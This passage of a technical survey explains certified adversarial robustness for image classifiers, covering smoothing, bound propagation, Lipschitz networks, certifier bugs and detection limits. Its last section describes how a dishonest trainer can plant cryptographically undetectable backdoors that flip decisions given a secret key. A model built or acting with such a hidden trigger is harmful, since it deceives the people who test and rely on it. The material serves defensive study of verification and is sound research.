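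The main drawback is the sampling. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is just under 1.15 instead of 1.16, and there is up to a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Even when every copy agrees, the largest radius that can be certified is about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

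Predictions without a certificate take less computing time. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image by slightly less than the certified radius, so that the vote is nearly tied. The proof still holds for the ideal vote, but the sampled classifier will often give no answer. *RRISE* (2026) still describes the sampling as a barrier for applications that need quick responses, and trains a second model to replace it.

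### More noise, less accuracy

For a fixed p_A, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise also hides more of the image, which lowers p_A and causes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues chose the best of several noise levels for each radius on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
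| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the best noise level varies greatly from image to image, so no single level does well at both small and large radii. They used a second network to choose the level for each image. Because an attacker might alter the image to change that choice, they also smoothed the second network and certified that its choice is stable. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On CIFAR-10, this method raised certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 by 16% to 20% relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise, and required about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

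Removing the noise before classification helped much more. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model and then through an ordinary accurate classifier, neither of which they had trained. The proof still applies because the two models together are just another base network.

At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from Cohen and colleagues' 49% to 71.1%, and standard accuracy rose from their 67% to 82.8%. Both improved because the classifier receives something close to a clean image. A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because each further step adds a little noise and can only destroy information about the original image.

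Part of the gain comes from larger models and extra training data, which the earlier methods lacked. The method passes only the weaker of the two tests for improving both accuracies, since the same classifier scored 88.6% on ImageNet without any defense. At a radius of 3.0, the method certified only 13.1% of images, fewer than several earlier methods.

A later refinement of the approach, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), reports 79% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 64% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. Carlini and colleagues had reached 77.1% and 54.3% at that radius.

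### Bound propagation

Other certificates need no sampling. Interval bound propagation starts with the range each color value can take within the budget, then computes the range of every value in each successive layer, up to the class scores. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the goal as a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class. An image gets a certificate only if all these bounds are positive, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains for a related method.

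The ranges become too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes x, and another computes 1 − x. Their sum is always 1, but each unit has the range 0.4 to 0.6, so the method adds these ranges and gets 0.8 to 1.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final ranges are too wide to be useful.

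Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which limits what the networks can learn. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that SABR, a training method of this kind, reached 52.0% standard and 35.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attack left 35.7% of images correctly classified, 0.4 points above the certified accuracy. The proof is therefore nearly exact here, and certified accuracy is low because the network itself misclassifies many images under attack.

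### Networks that change slowly

A third kind of certificate depends on how fast the class scores can change, measured by the Lipschitz constant L. In ℓ2 distance, the answer cannot change within a radius of

(top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because a perturbation can lower one score while raising the other. If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the certified radius is 0.5/1.41 ≈ 0.35. Computing the radius takes one run of the network and has no sampling error.

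The constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this bound is usually far too high. With 20 layers that can each double a change, the product is about a million, and even a lead of 10 certifies almost nothing. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It combines information from neighboring parts of the image by shifting features sideways, which also preserves length.

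Because these operations take little compute, the researchers could train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling a network's width raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Training on generated images, the remedy that worked best for adversarial training, also raised the same CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%.

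On all of ImageNet, however, the largest network reached only 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, far below smoothing with a diffusion model. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are also hard to certify this way because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified with this approach at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

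### The gap between certified and empirical defenses

These CIFAR-10 results compare certified networks with adversarially trained ones at the same budgets:

| Budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SABR | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD training, no extra images | 87.5% | 51.0% | – |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |
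| ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 91.2% | – | 65.5% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Adversarial training, baseline of Yin and colleagues | 92.4% | 75.7% | – |

At the ℓ∞ budget, SABR trails the network of Bartoldson and colleagues by about 42 points in standard accuracy and 38 points in robust accuracy. That network had extra training images, so a fairer comparison is PGD training without them, which leads SABR by about 35 and 16 points. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, not SABR, lead among certified methods at this budget.

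The ℓ2 gap is much smaller, at about 1 point of standard accuracy and 10 points of robust accuracy. The true difference in robustness may be smaller still, because the certified 65.5% is a lower bound and the empirical 75.7% is an upper bound. But the smoothed classifier was trained on a much larger image collection, and a stronger empirical network would widen the gap. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network, the newest certified network in this range, has 92.7% standard accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42.

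### Changes and errors outside the proof

A certificate applies only to a specified set of changes to an image. One network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness* had a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 was only 21.0%. The attack can make changes whose ℓ2 length is about twelve times the certified radius, so this result doesn't contradict the proof.

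A guarantee against one kind of change rarely gives a useful guarantee against another. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of at most 1/√150,528, or about two-thirds of one level out of 255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also calls the ℓ∞ radii of smoothing inherently small. Neither guarantee covers spatial attacks, stickers or fog. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a certificate against a limited number of edits, but a jailbreak can rewrite an entire prompt.

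The program that computes a certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although some of those images had adversarial examples within that distance.

The power method, which estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant by repeated multiplication, is a common source of error. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, the radius is about 22% too large. Another method avoids this problem by approaching the constant from above. Rounding matters too. Hu and colleagues train with low-precision numbers to save time, so whether their constant is valid depends on the arithmetic throughout. Attacks are therefore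 still useful for testing certified defenses, since a single adversarial example inside a certified radius shows that the program is faulty or, with smoothing, that the sample was unlucky.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Mathematical arguments can also test whether a claim about an uncertified defense is plausible. Many defenses try only to detect altered images and reject them, which seems easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works at distance ε implies a classifier that works at distance ε/2:

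1. Give the altered image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds if the detector is robust on the original image, because the original is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must label it correctly. Similarly, error-correcting codes can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε.

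The search would take far too long for the classifier to be practical. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. A claimed detector therefore deserves as much skepticism as the classifier it implies.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Another had a reported robust accuracy of at least 74% on handwritten digits, at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Certified defenses, whose robust accuracy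 is proven, fit the theorem closely. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The result does not prove the 12 claims false, because unlimited computation at test time might make robust classification easier. It also requires a true distance measure, so it does not cover stickers, whose size is usually given as a number of adjacent pixels.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

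Testing is even more limited if the person who trained the model is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change any decision by slightly altering the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

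Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a key. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model switches its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two models differ, so the altered model passes every accuracy test and withstands every attack that the original would. Someone who examined its weights might still notice the signature checker.

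The second construction is hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The company draws those weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret direction to any input reverses the sign of every feature, and therefore the answer. Detecting this direction would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

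If a training method of this simple kind produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could produce a backdoored one with an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient attack or inspection could tell the two apart. No efficient and sound certifier could regularly approve the robust classifiers either. Such a certifier would have to reject the backdoored ones, so it could distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

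Certified defenses escape this problem only if they are designed so that the model the user actually receives can be certified. Smoothing meets this condition because its guarantee holds for any base network, including a malicious one. If the user adds the noise, a backdoor cannot change the ideal vote within the certified radius. But a trainer who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that uses larger changes, and enough noise to block those might make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also found that further training may not remove a backdoor, and that checking the trainer's computation is not enough unless the user also controls the random numbers.
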